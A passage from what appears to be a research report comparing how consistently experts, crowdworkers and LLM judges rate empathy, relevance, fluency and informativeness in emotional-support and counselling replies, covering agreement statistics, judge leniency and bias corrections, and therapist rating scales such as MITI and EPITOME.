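One pair of experts had a kappa of 0.11 on fluency, the lowest expert figure in the study, even though fluency looks like the easiest quality to judge. Kumar and colleagues blame vague questions for the low agreement on this set, and the fluency question does ask about both ease of understanding and accurate language. A ceiling effect probably contributed too, since people wrote these replies and most must have been readable.

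Of the 21 questions, the closest to informativeness asks how much practical advice the reply gives, and the experts' kappas on it ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. If a scoring guide defines informativeness as useful advice, raters may well agree on it more than on the other three criteria.

The EmpatheticDialogues questions also overlap heavily. Kumar and colleagues measured this with the variance inflation factor, which shows how well a rater's scores on the other questions predict the scores on one of them:

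variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the other questions predict. The factor is 1 if they predict none of it and 10 if they predict 90%. It was above 10 for all three EmpatheticDialogues questions and for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. An expert's scores for empathy and relevance therefore nearly determined the score for fluency.

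This is hard to reconcile with the kappas. If fluency scores followed almost entirely from the other two, the experts should have agreed about fluency nearly as well as about empathy and relevance, but they didn't. The calculation might explain the discrepancy, because some statistical software measures prediction against zero instead of the average score unless the user adds a constant. Without the constant, the factor is high whenever all the scores are well above zero, as when an expert gives nearly everything a 4 or 5. The overlap is probably real, but it may be smaller than a factor of 10 implies.

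A high factor also can't separate a halo effect from a real link between the qualities. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that. Three psychiatrists scored 360 LLM replies to invented mental health messages from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including empathy, relevance and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply sets out the limits of what an LLM can do.

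One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, while the correlations for the other two were 0.40 and 0.05. All three had read the same replies, so a real link between the two qualities can't explain the difference. The 0.05 means little because that psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies the same score for boundaries, leaving almost no variation to correlate. But the gap between 0.90 and 0.40 suggests that the halo effect is much stronger in some raters than in others.

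### Visible behaviour and inferred understanding

The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed most on things they could point to in the text. The median kappa was 0.77 for practical advice, 0.76 for exploring the person's experiences, 0.70 for turning the conversation towards oneself, and 0.69 for both unsolicited advice and encouraging the person to say more.

Raters agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding. EPITOME's question on this had a median kappa of 0.29, and Lend an Ear's, which asks about paraphrasing, reached 0.43. Agreement on whether a reply validated the person's emotions was 0.39.

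In the invented example at the start of this report, raters would easily agree that the chatbot never asks about the lost sleep. They would agree less about whether "especially when it has happened before" shows understanding or only repeats what the user wrote. This supports the approach of Finch and colleagues, who had raters mark behaviours instead of giving scores.

Perceived Empathy is one exception to the pattern. Raters judge how far a reply would make the person feel understood or validated, which requires guessing at a stranger's feelings, yet the experts' median kappas were 0.60 and 0.65. One possible reason is that the nine questions overlap so much. The experts may have been rating the overall quality of each reply every time, and people can agree on that without agreeing on what it means to show understanding.

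Agreement also varied by question when two experts scored the same 60 emotional-support replies for Chi and colleagues. Kappa was 0.80 for how much a reply soothes, 0.69 for how much it reframes the problem, and 0.40 for how much it endorses. The 95% confidence interval for endorsing runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so 60 replies are too few to tell whether the experts barely agreed or agreed well. Kumar and colleagues had only 50 conversations per question, so the order of questions with similar kappas could easily be due to chance.

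### Crowdworkers against experts

Crowdworkers' scores agreed poorly with the experts', with a median kappa of 0.33 over the 21 questions (the paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its detailed results support 0.33). Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the questions.

One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings, because it treats a personal problem as one everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed. The others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

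In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. On Reddit, a reply to a lonely poster asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts considered this weak exploration because it sends the person elsewhere for support, while the crowdworker gave it the highest score.

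Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers may put in less effort than experts, or may give people credit for meaning well. They doubt that training or averaging would bring crowdworkers up to the experts' level. The EPITOME crowdworkers had up to an hour of training with feedback, and their kappa with the experts on exploration was still only 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't match the experts either. But an hour is short, and only one crowdworker rated each EPITOME reply, so the study is a weak test of what well-trained lay raters could do together.

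In a later study, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that lay people reliably judge replies that meet experts' criteria to be more empathic. Lay raters may therefore agree with experts about empathy more than their scores suggest.

Overall, the LLM agreed with the experts better than the crowdworkers did, with a median kappa of 0.60. Northwestern University's press release for the study, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes LLMs as almost as good as experts and much better than lay people. But on the questions closest to the rubric, the LLM was ahead only on empathy. Crowdworkers matched the experts better on relevance (0.56 against 0.23) and fluency (0.35 against 0.27).

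The comparison between the LLM and the experts also slightly favours the LLM. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts with one another in pairs, but compared the LLM with the median of all three experts' ratings, which varies less than any one expert's ratings. Chi and colleagues make this point about their own results and warn against concluding that an LLM outperforms human raters because it agrees with their average.

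The choice of statistic can also mislead readers. Papers on LLM judges often report F1, a score up to 100 based on exact matches with a reference label. Kumar and colleagues' experts had an F1 about twice as high on EPITOME (63.9) as on Perceived Empathy (32.0), although their kappas were higher on Perceived Empathy. F1 was higher on EPITOME because exact matches are easier on its three-point scale than on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, and F1 gives no credit for being one point out.

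### What training and shared definitions achieve

Experts can agree more closely than the three in Kumar and colleagues' study did. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which trained coders assessed 15-minute conversations for verbal person-centredness, another measure of supportive talk, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73.

In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues, 2025), two licensed psychotherapists first agreed on a definition for every point of their scales. They then separately scored eight trainee therapists' and six LLMs' answers to therapy scenarios, without knowing who had written which answer. The ICC was 0.78 for empathy and 0.55 to 0.76 for the other criteria, with an average of 0.67.

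Writing the definitions together probably helped the raters agree, but so did the material they rated. The trainees averaged 3.14 for empathy at the first test and the LLMs 4.33, and a gap that large gives raters clear differences to agree on. The ICC was lowest for keeping to the principles of the therapy, which ought to be easier to see in the text than empathy.

Agreement between raters can vary widely within a single project. In *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese emotional-support chatbot and used several groups of raters. Two experienced counselling professionals rated 216 LLM-rewritten counsellor replies from the training data. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, was 0.69 for whether the reply resembled real counselling, 0.66 for empathy and 0.68 for naturalness. The average score for resemblance was 4.67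 out of 5, so the high AC2 on that measure is little evidence that the two could tell better replies from worse ones.

Fifty master's students in clinical or counselling psychology then rated replies from the finished chatbot and competing chatbots, with five students rating each reply. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.69 for fluency, 0.77 for empathy and 0.73 for helpfulness. Eight clinicians rated replies from an overlapping set of chatbots and from human counsellors. Despite a manual and standardised training, their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.43 for empathy and 0.49 to 0.55 for the other criteria.

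A ceiling effect can't explain the clinicians' lower agreement, because their average empathy scores for the different sources ranged from 0.33 to 1.52 on a scale from 0 to 2. The students may have agreed more because they were more alike, all in their mid-twenties and from one university. The clinicians worked in different settings, and their professional experience ranged from almost none to more than five years.

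| Raters | What they rated | Agreement on empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' three experts | People's replies in everyday conversations | Weighted kappa 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Napiwotzki and colleagues' two psychotherapists | Trainees' and LLMs' answers to therapy scenarios | ICC 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues' two counselling professionals | Counsellor replies rewritten by an LLM | AC2 0.66 |
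| Wang and colleagues' 50 students | Chatbot replies | Fleiss' kappa 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues' eight clinicians | Chatbot and counsellor replies | Krippendorff's alpha 0.43 |
| Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists | LLM replies to invented messages | ICC 0.20 |

The rows use different agreement coefficients, so small gaps between them mean nothing, but the gap between 0.20 and 0.78 is too large to come from method alone. Preparation doesn't explain it either, since the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing their disagreements.

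The psychiatrists' ICCs in Jafari and colleagues' study are low partly because of the replies they rated. The replies came from four LLMs (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2), and the psychiatrists' scores for a reply were typically only about half a point from their average. Scores this close, with an ICC this low, suggest that the replies were similar in quality. The psychiatrists also differed in leniency. The most lenient psychiatrist's empathy scores averaged 1.24 points higher than the strictest's, and the form of ICC used in the study counts this difference as error.

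### Error or real difference

People who build and test chatbots usually treat disagreement between raters as error, such as a tired rater misreading a message or a new one misunderstanding a point on the scale. On this view, the remedy for low agreement is better guides and more raters, because averaging cancels the mistakes. Jafari and colleagues' empathy ratings had a reliability of 0.20 for one psychiatrist and 0.44 for the mean of three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of 12 psychiatrists' ratings would have a reliability of 0.75.

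But if raters differ because they want different things from a reply, adding more of them produces a precise average of incompatible opinions.

The starkest example of disagreement is in *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (Luo, Warren and colleagues, 2024). Three men who had had prostate cancer surgery read 70 questions that similar patients had sent to their doctors. For each question, they chose the more empathic of two replies, one from the doctor and one from ChatGPT, without knowing which was which. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of −0.15. Luo and colleagues then took the majority vote on each question, and ChatGPT won about 73% of them.

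Three people choosing between two replies always produce a majority, so having a winner for every question is not evidence of agreement. The published figures imply that all three patients chose the same reply for only about 10 to 15 of the 70 questions, fewer than the roughly 18 to 22 expected if they had voted independently with the same overall preference for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's lead is still too large to be due to chance. The patients preferred ChatGPT overall but disagreed on most questions. This result could help a hospital choose a system, but it doesn't show which reply would comfort a given patient.

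Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that the differences were matters of principle. The most lenient asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply could drive them away. The strictest emphasised cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the LLM reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. When the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the strictest gave the same reply a 2 in 96% of cases, so averaging their scores would produce a 3 that neither had given.

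Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view. One of the three said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Longer training might only teach raters to conform. They also point to earlier research that treats disagreement as information, including a dataset of safety ratings in which raters' demographic backgrounds predicted how they disagreed.

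Jafari and colleagues' evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different, coherent philosophies leaves room for doubt. People asked to explain their scores tend to offer such a philosophy, whether or not it guided their scoring. Part of the evidence also depends on whether high scores are good or bad on two of the scales. Jafari and colleagues call the strictest psychiatrist consistent because that person gave the lowest empathy scores and saw the most potential harm. But they state elsewhere that 5 is the best score on every criterion, in which case the same psychiatrist saw the least harm. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once. Scoring the same replies again a month later would show how much of the disagreement is stable opinion and how much is noise.

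Better questions could also reduce disagreement over boundaries. Three psychiatrists would almost certainly agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, since they can check the text, but whether it should do so is a matter of values. A single score from 1 to 5 combines both questions. An empathy score also mixes different judgments if some raters look for warmth and others for accurate understanding.

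Experts can also agree with one another and still be poor guides to how the recipient felt, so their agreement doesn't settle whose view should count. In the Perceived Empathy data, the support-seekers, who had shared their troubles, also rated how understood and accepted the replies made them feel. On those six questions, the experts agreed fairly well with one another, with median kappas of 0.55 to 0.65. Their median agreement with the support-seekers was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both give high scores out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar without any shared judgement.

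The evidence fits a mixture of rater error and real differences of opinion, and how to handle disagreement depends on the criterion. Disagreement over fluency, or over whether a reply gives advice, is mostly error, so averaging the scores is appropriate and a clearer guide should reduce it. Much of the disagreement over empathy is probably real, so a reply with a middling average may be one that some people like and others find cold. Publishing the spread of scores would show such a split. It also helps to choose raters who resemble the intended users and to report separate averages for groups that consistently differ.

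Jafari and colleagues suggest asking raters to state their clinical approach before they begin, and sending the replies they disagree on most for closer human review. Their psychiatrists disagreed by 0.60 points about replies to suicidal users and by 0.46 about replies concerning ADHD. The difference is small, but average scores hide it, and bad replies could do the most harm to suicidal users.

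## Language models as raters

Expert rating is slow. Badawi and colleagues estimate that their psychiatric raters spent between 80 and 170 hours on 1,000 conversations. Few developers can pay for that every time they change a chatbot, so many use an LLM judge instead. Whether this works depends heavily on the criterion and on whether the developer wants to rank whole chatbots or score single replies.

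### Setting up an LLM judge

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the criteria, a description of the points on the scale, the user's message, the reply, and instructions to return scores in a fixed format that a program can read. Badawi and colleagues put seven criteria in one prompt and described every point on the scale for each. For informativeness, a 5 means very informative with rich, relevant detail, a 3 means somewhat useful but limited, and a 1 means no informative value. The LLM returns seven scores, an overall score and a one-sentence explanation. The human experts used the same scoring guide.

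When an LLM gives its scores before its explanation, the explanation can justify the scores but can't influence them, unless the model also reasons before it answers. In *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, the LLM first copies out numbered quotes from the conversation, then picks a score from 1 to 10, then justifies it by quote number. The program rejects any score without a supporting quote. This makes scores easier to check, although an accurate quote doesn't guarantee that the score follows from it.

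Researchers can also show the LLM some replies that people have already scored. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. Their LLM judges decided whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question left out anything the patient needed, a criterion close to informativeness. On a three-point scale with no examples, the open model Llama 3.3 caught 4% of the incomplete answers in one dataset. With examples and step-by-step instructions, it caught 47%.

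Much of that gain came from stricter scoring, so the share of faults caught overstates how much the examples helped. A better measure is the AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 with the examples, but GPT-5 mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. No combination of model, scale and examples got above 0.66, excluding a test in which the judges used the same checklists that had produced the reference labels.

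### GPT-4 in 2023

Qian and colleagues ran an early test of an LLM judge on this rubric's criteria. They had GPT-4 repeat their pairwise comparisons and correlated its choices with those of the human annotators. Spearman's correlation was 0.485 for empathy, 0.467 for coherence and 0.397 for informativeness. They concluded that LLMs had the potential to stand in for human evaluators.

The result concerns choices between replies, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 could have given the 1-to-5 scores for which the paper is usually cited. There is also no matching correlation between two human annotators, so 0.485 could be close to the best possible or well short of it.

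### MentalAlign-70k

Badawi and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026 on their 1,000 counselling messages, in a dataset they call MentalAlign-70k. Each message had nine LLM replies and one from the source data, usually a therapist's reply or an edited version of one. The three experts scored all ten without knowing where they came from. Four LLM judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) scored the same replies on the same seven criteria, giving 70,000 scores per judge. The criteria include relevance, which stands in for coherence, but not fluency.

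The table gives the range across the four judges. The two ICC columns compare average scores over the 1,000 conversations, and the last two columns cover single replies.

| Criterion | Consistency (ICC) | Absolute agreement (ICC) | Judge's average minus experts' | *Correlation, single replies* | *Weighted kappa, single replies* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.61 |
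| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.35 |

The judges agreed with the experts most closely on informativeness. They ranked the sources of replies in much the same order, and three of the four also gave similar scores. The fourth, GPT-4o, scored almost half a point higher than the experts.

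The judges also ordered the sources well on empathy, but all four were lenient. In one published example, a user describes constant worry and feeling fat. The experts gave seven of the ten replies a 3 for empathy, while GPT-4o gave nine of the ten a 5 and the other a 4.

Relevance is the weakest of the three, partly because the experts scored nearly all the LLMs between 4.4 and 4.9, leaving little variation to agree on.

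### What the nine averages contain

Each ICC is calculated from nine averages. The experts' published averages are consistent only if those nine are for eight LLMs and the original replies from the source data, although Badawi and colleagues describe them as nine models, left after they removed each judge's scores for its own model. The experts must then have given the original replies about 2.8 for empathy and 2.5 for informativeness, while the lowest-scoring LLM got 3.6 and 3.3.

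In the comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap between the original replies and the LLMs' replies accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the experts' average empathy ratings and over half for informativeness. The high consistency therefore largely reflects agreement that the original replies were worse. It is weaker evidence that raters would agree on which of two good LLMs is better, which is what a developer choosing between them needs to know.

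The original replies are probably also why the confidence intervals for empathy are so wide. The researchers calculated them with a bootstrap over the nine rows, and about a third of the samples leave out the original replies. GPT-4o's consistency for empathy was 0.84, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

Badawi and colleagues use the width of these intervals to label each judge's reliability on each criterion as good, moderate or poor. They chose the cut-offs, 0.355 and 0.560, from the observed widths so that about a third of the 28 results would fall in each group. Nine are labelled good, ten moderate and nine poor. If every judge had been twice as precise, the same method would still have labelled about nine results poor.

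The labels also don't depend on how high the ICC is. GPT-4o's consistency on relevance was 0.53, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.83, and was labeled moderate. Gemini's consistency on helpfulness was 0.73, with almost the same interval, but was labeled poor because the interval was 0.002 wider. The ICCs and intervals are much more useful than the labels.

### From averages to single replies

The appendix gives enough to work out how well the judges scored single replies. It reports the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared gap between a judge's score and the experts', along with the bias (the judge's average minus the experts') and the standard deviations (SDs). From these:

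correlation = (expert variance + judge variance + bias² − MSE) / (2 × expert SD × judge SD)

weighted kappa = 1 − MSE / (expert variance + judge variance + bias²)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on empathy, the expert variance is 0.958, the judge variance 0.518, the squared bias 0.411 and the MSE 1.181. Weighted kappa with quadratic weights is therefore 1 − 1.181 / 1.887, or 0.37, and the correlation is 0.50. The same calculation for each judge gives the last two columns of the table.

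Badawi and colleagues argue that MSE misleads, citing Claude's MSE of 0.021 on empathy as falsely reassuring. But that figure is the residual mean square from the ICC calculation, which is also abbreviated MSE and is computed from the nine averages. The mean squared error for single replies is 1.18, which is too large to be reassuring.

MentalAlign-70k and Kumar and colleagues' study give similar results for empathy when both use weighted kappa on single items. The figure is 0.30 to 0.39 in MentalAlign-70k, and Kumar and colleagues found 0.35 between an LLM and experts on the EmpatheticDialogues empathy question. MentalAlign-70k's consistency of 0.84 to 0.91 for empathy looks far better because it is a different measure. For relevance, weighted kappa is 0.28 to 0.35 in MentalAlign-70k and 0.23 in Kumar and colleagues' study. The LLM's median across all of Kumar and colleagues' questions is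 higher (0.60), largely because of questions about visible behaviour, such as giving advice. Informativeness, at 0.52 to 0.61 in MentalAlign-70k, fits that pattern.

LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 could rank sources of replies that differed a lot, but they were much weaker at rating single replies, especially for empathy. Only Kumar and colleagues tested an LLM on fluency, and its ratings also agreed poorly with the experts'.

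Part of the weakness may come from the experts' scores. The researchers report that the experts spent five to ten minutes on each conversation, which is 4 to 9 seconds per score, including the time to read ten replies. They don't report how closely the three experts agreed. If one expert's scores were as unreliable as a single psychiatrist's empathy scores in Jafari and colleagues' study (0.20), even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only about 0.45, the square root of 0.20. The judges' correlations of 0.47 to 0.50 could then be close to the limit, or they could reflect poor judging, and the published data can't distinguish the two.

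### Giving the same score twice

An LLM can score the same conversation differently each time, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, measured this variation separately from the models' agreement with experts. They used newer models than MentalAlign-70k did: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Each model scored 18 counselling sessions in Japanese three times on five scales, including empathy and overall quality. LLMs had played both the counsellor and the client. Eight to ten counselling experts, from a panel of fifteen, also rated each session.

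The ICC between repeated runs of the same LLM ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, with 0.84 to 0.93 for empathy and 0.51 to 0.82 for overall quality. The lowest values were for how well the counsellor responded to the client's reasons for not changing. The simulated clients rarely gave such reasons, so there was little to score, and the experts barely agreed on this scale either.

A model's scores can be stable across runs without helping to tell better sessions from worse ones. GPT-5.5 gave 12 of the 18 sessions exactly 4 for empathy in all three runs. These 12 were all the sessions in which the counsellor had a structured prompt, which set out the steps of the conversation and required two reflective replies before each question.

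All four LLMs were lenient, averaging 1.2 to 1.9 points above the experts on overall quality. These gaps are larger than any in MentalAlign-70k, even though the models are newer. The LLMs also did not always get the order right. The table compares six sessions in which GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor with a minimal prompt to six in which it had the structured prompt.

| Rater | Overall quality, minimal prompt | Overall quality, structured prompt |
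|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored the other sessions about half a point higher, and Opus scored the two kinds almost equally. The LLMs' explanations of their scores often praised a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick movement towards a plan, while the experts complained of shallow reflection of feelings and too much directing. On the narrower empathy scale, all four LLMs also rated the structured sessions higher. This suggests that "overall quality" left too much to the LLMs' interpretation.

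The study is small, the experts did not train together, and a single expert's ICC was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. But averaging the ratings of eight to ten experts gives a far more reliable reference than one expert's ratings, and the gap in overall quality between the two prompts is large.

Even if the judge scores consistently, a chatbot's score from a single conversation is a poor guide to how it will treat the next user. Chacón Sartori had an LLM play users in distress and ran each scenario with each chatbot five times. Claude Opus 4.7's scores for offering suitable crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. GPT-5.5 had scored 6 for detecting a crisis in the original test, but averaged 9.4 over the five new runs. The judge may have caused some of this variation, but its randomness setting was zero, so most of the variation probably came from the conversations.

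### Matching the experts and still being wrong

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with one another, but that standard is easy to meet when the experts disagree.

In a preliminary part of the EMPATH study, two licensed psychologists read synthetic support conversations in Mexican Spanish and chose between two undisclosed chatbots. They agreed on 8 of the 17 conversations they both judged (47%). The LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with one psychologist on 16 of 21 conversations (76%) and with the other on 9 of 15 (60%). Chacón Sartori concludes that the judge met or exceeded the reference ceiling for a subjective task.

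With two options, though, random choice would produce about 50% agreement, so it would also have met that standard. The 76% is stronger evidence, since chance would produce a result at least that high only about once in 75 attempts. The 60% could easily be chance. The samples are tiny, and the author's employer built one of the two chatbots. At most, the result shows that the judge's choices partly matched one psychologist's preferences.

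Averaging the experts' scores makes an LLM judge look more accurate than it is. In Chi and colleagues' study, two raters had a weighted kappa of only 0.40 with each other on whether a reply endorses the user's view of events. Two LLMs, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the raters' mean.

Some of that gain comes from averaging the two raters' scores. If two raters agree at 0.40, the reliability of their mean is 0.57 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A third, equally noisy rater would correlate with that mean at about 0.48 (the square root of 0.40 × 0.57). The rest of the gap, from 0.48 to about 0.64, might mean that the LLMs were less noisy than one person, but it could equally be chance, because the interval around the raters' 0.40 is wide. The researchers also chose replies that covered a wide range of Qwen's own endorsement scores, which makes agreement easier.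 On soothing, the LLMs agreed less closely with the raters' mean (0.67 and 0.72) than the raters agreed with each other.

Raters can also agree on a score for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues looked at medical answers that both a clinician and an LLM judge had marked as incomplete, and found that the two raters' reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the LLM flagged missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both points may be fair, but if a developer fixed only what the LLM had flagged, the answer would still lack the clinician's warning.

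Experts and LLMs can also make the same mistake. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study, for instance, agreed poorly with the people who had received the replies, so an LLM that matched those experts perfectly would agree just as poorly with the recipients.

### Self-preference and length

Agreement between two LLM judges is weaker evidence still, because they may have learned the same habits. Chi and colleagues found that Qwen and Claude agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.78, more than either agreed with the human raters on any of the three behaviours. They warn that the two models may share blind spots about text written by LLMs.

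Earlier research has found that LLMs tend to favour replies from their own model family. Most researchers now try to keep LLMs from judging models in their own family, but not always completely. Badawi and colleagues say they excluded cases such as GPT-4o judging GPT-4o mini, but their averages imply that they removed only one model per judge and kept GPT-4o's scores for GPT-4o mini. This probably made little difference, since the experts also ranked GPT-4o mini near the top.

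The EMPATH study had judges from two companies score the same 57 conversations. The judges were within one point of each other on 93% of scores and ranked the three chatbots in the same order. But GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.16 points with Anthropic's judge and 0.63 with OpenAI's. This could reflect self-preference or a harmless difference in what the two judges penalise, and it's hard to tell which with 19 conversations per chatbot. Using judges from several companies is a sensible precaution if the paper reports their scores separately.

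LLM judges can also mistake length for quality, much as crowdworkers seem to have done with informativeness. The EMPATH prompt tells the judge that a brief reply with good technique is better than a long one full of therapeutic vocabulary. Chi and colleagues compared replies written as a friend with replies written as a therapist, and the LLMs scored the therapist's as more soothing. After they adjusted for length, that difference was no longer reliable, while the difference in endorsement grew.

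Adjusting for length can also remove real differences. A more direct test is to add a few empty sentences to some replies and see whether their scores go up.

### Correcting for leniency

If a judge is always lenient by the same amount, a developer can subtract that amount from every score. Badawi and colleagues recommend this for judges that rank well but score too high. In their example, a judge gives every model exactly 0.8 more than the experts do, so subtracting 0.8 makes its scores match the experts'.

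The real judges improve much less. On empathy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error for a single reply (the square root of the MSE) was 1.09 points. Subtracting its average bias of 0.64 reduces this to 0.88. A rater who ignored the replies and gave each one the experts' average of 4.05 would have a typical error of 0.98, so the uncorrected judge was less accurate than a constant rating and the corrected one is only slightly more accurate. The other three judges show the same pattern, with typical errors of 0.85 to 0.90 after correction.

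Subtraction can't recover distinctions that the judge never made. If it gave nine replies a 5, they all become 4.36.

The judges' leniency also varies with the model being rated. Averaged over all four judges and seven criteria, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.13 above the experts' ratings and Claude 3.5 Haiku's scored 0.62 above. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the experts had already given GPT-4o 4.76, which left little room for higher scores. As a result, the judges ranked Haiku fourth of the nine LLMs instead of seventh, where the experts placed it. Subtracting the same amount from every model's score would not change the judges' ranking.

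The same problem is larger in the study by Kiuchi and colleagues, where GPT-5.5 scored overall quality 1.53 points higher than the experts on average. Subtracting 1.53 from its scores corrects the average, but GPT-5.5 still rates the minimal-prompt sessions above the structured ones (3.08 to 2.61), while the experts rated the structured ones higher (3.22 to 2.39).

To correct a language model judge's bias, a developer needs human scores for replies from the systems being compared, and needs to check the bias separately for each system and criterion. A few hundred such scores would also show whether the judge scores good replies higher than bad ones. If it doesn't, subtracting the bias won't fix the problem.

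The alternative is to change the scoring guide to give the judge less room to be lenient. Chacón Sartori broke each of 19 criteria into five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one question about the user's safety, and scored each criterion by the share of questions passed. The average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14 out of 10. Ten criteria dropped by at least a point, and five rose.

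The chatbots' ranking also changed. GPT-5.5 had led Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.79 to 8.63, but Opus led by 7.63 to 6.95 under the stricter guide. The yes-or-no version is easier to check and closer to the behaviour labels that Finch and colleagues preferred. But no clinician scored these conversations under either guide, so we can't tell which ranking is right.

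## Comparison with the instruments used to rate therapists

Psychotherapy researchers have scored recorded sessions for decades to check whether the therapists in a trial delivered the treatment properly, and training courses use the same scales to assess students. These scales cover several things that the four-criterion rubric omits, such as whether therapist and client worked out a plan together. But it isn't clear that trained raters agree more closely on them than on the rubric, and most are designed for a human therapist and a full session.

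### How each instrument works

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for making a change, such as drinking less. Researchers use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) to check how well clinicians do it. In the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) ask coders to listen to a random 20-minute segment of a session and give the whole segment four global scores from 1 to 5, starting at 3 and moving up or down. The scores cover empathy, partnership, encouraging the client's reasons for change, and not dwelling on the reasons against it. The coders also count particular behaviours, including questions, persuasion, confrontation and reflections (statements that give back to clients what they have just said).

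Some of the counts become ratios. Suppose a clinician asks 12 questions and offers 18 reflections, eight of which add meaning to the client's words. That makes 1.5 reflections per question, and 44% of the reflections are "complex". Both figures meet the manual's thresholds for fair practice (1 and 40%) but not for good practice (2 and 50%). Moyers and colleagues say that the thresholds are based on expert opinion and that there are no validity data for them yet.

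The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) measures skill in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Raters score 11 items from 0 (poor) through 3 (satisfactory) to 6 (excellent). The items include setting an agenda, understanding, collaboration, pacing, homework and guided discovery, in which the therapist uses questions to help clients reach their own conclusions. The *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale (CTS-R)* (James, Blackburn and Reichelt, 2001) describes a revised version with 12 items.

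Raters use the observer form of the Working Alliance Inventory to judge how far counsellor and client agree on goals, cooperate on the work of therapy, and get on with each other. The score depends on what both of them say, so a rater can't sensibly give it to a single reply.

The Therapist Empathy Scale has nine items, such as concern, warmth and understanding of the client's feelings, and raters score each from 1 to 7. EPITOME, one of the question sets in Kumar and colleagues' study, was designed for written peer support instead of therapy sessions. It divides empathy into three mechanisms: reacting with emotion, showing understanding of the person's experience, and exploring what they haven't said. Raters score each mechanism 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong.

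Under EPITOME, the invented reply about the missed promotion would probably get a 2 for emotional reaction ("that must really hurt") and a 1 for understanding. It would get at most a 1 for exploration, because its only question is about ringing a colleague. A developer can learn more from these three scores than from a single 4 for empathy.

### What the instruments cover

The table compares the five instruments with the four-criterion rubric. "Partly" means that a related item covers some of the quality.

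| Quality | Four criteria | MITI | CTRS | Working Alliance Inventory | Therapist Empathy Scale | EPITOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes (understanding) | Partly (bond) | Yes | Yes |
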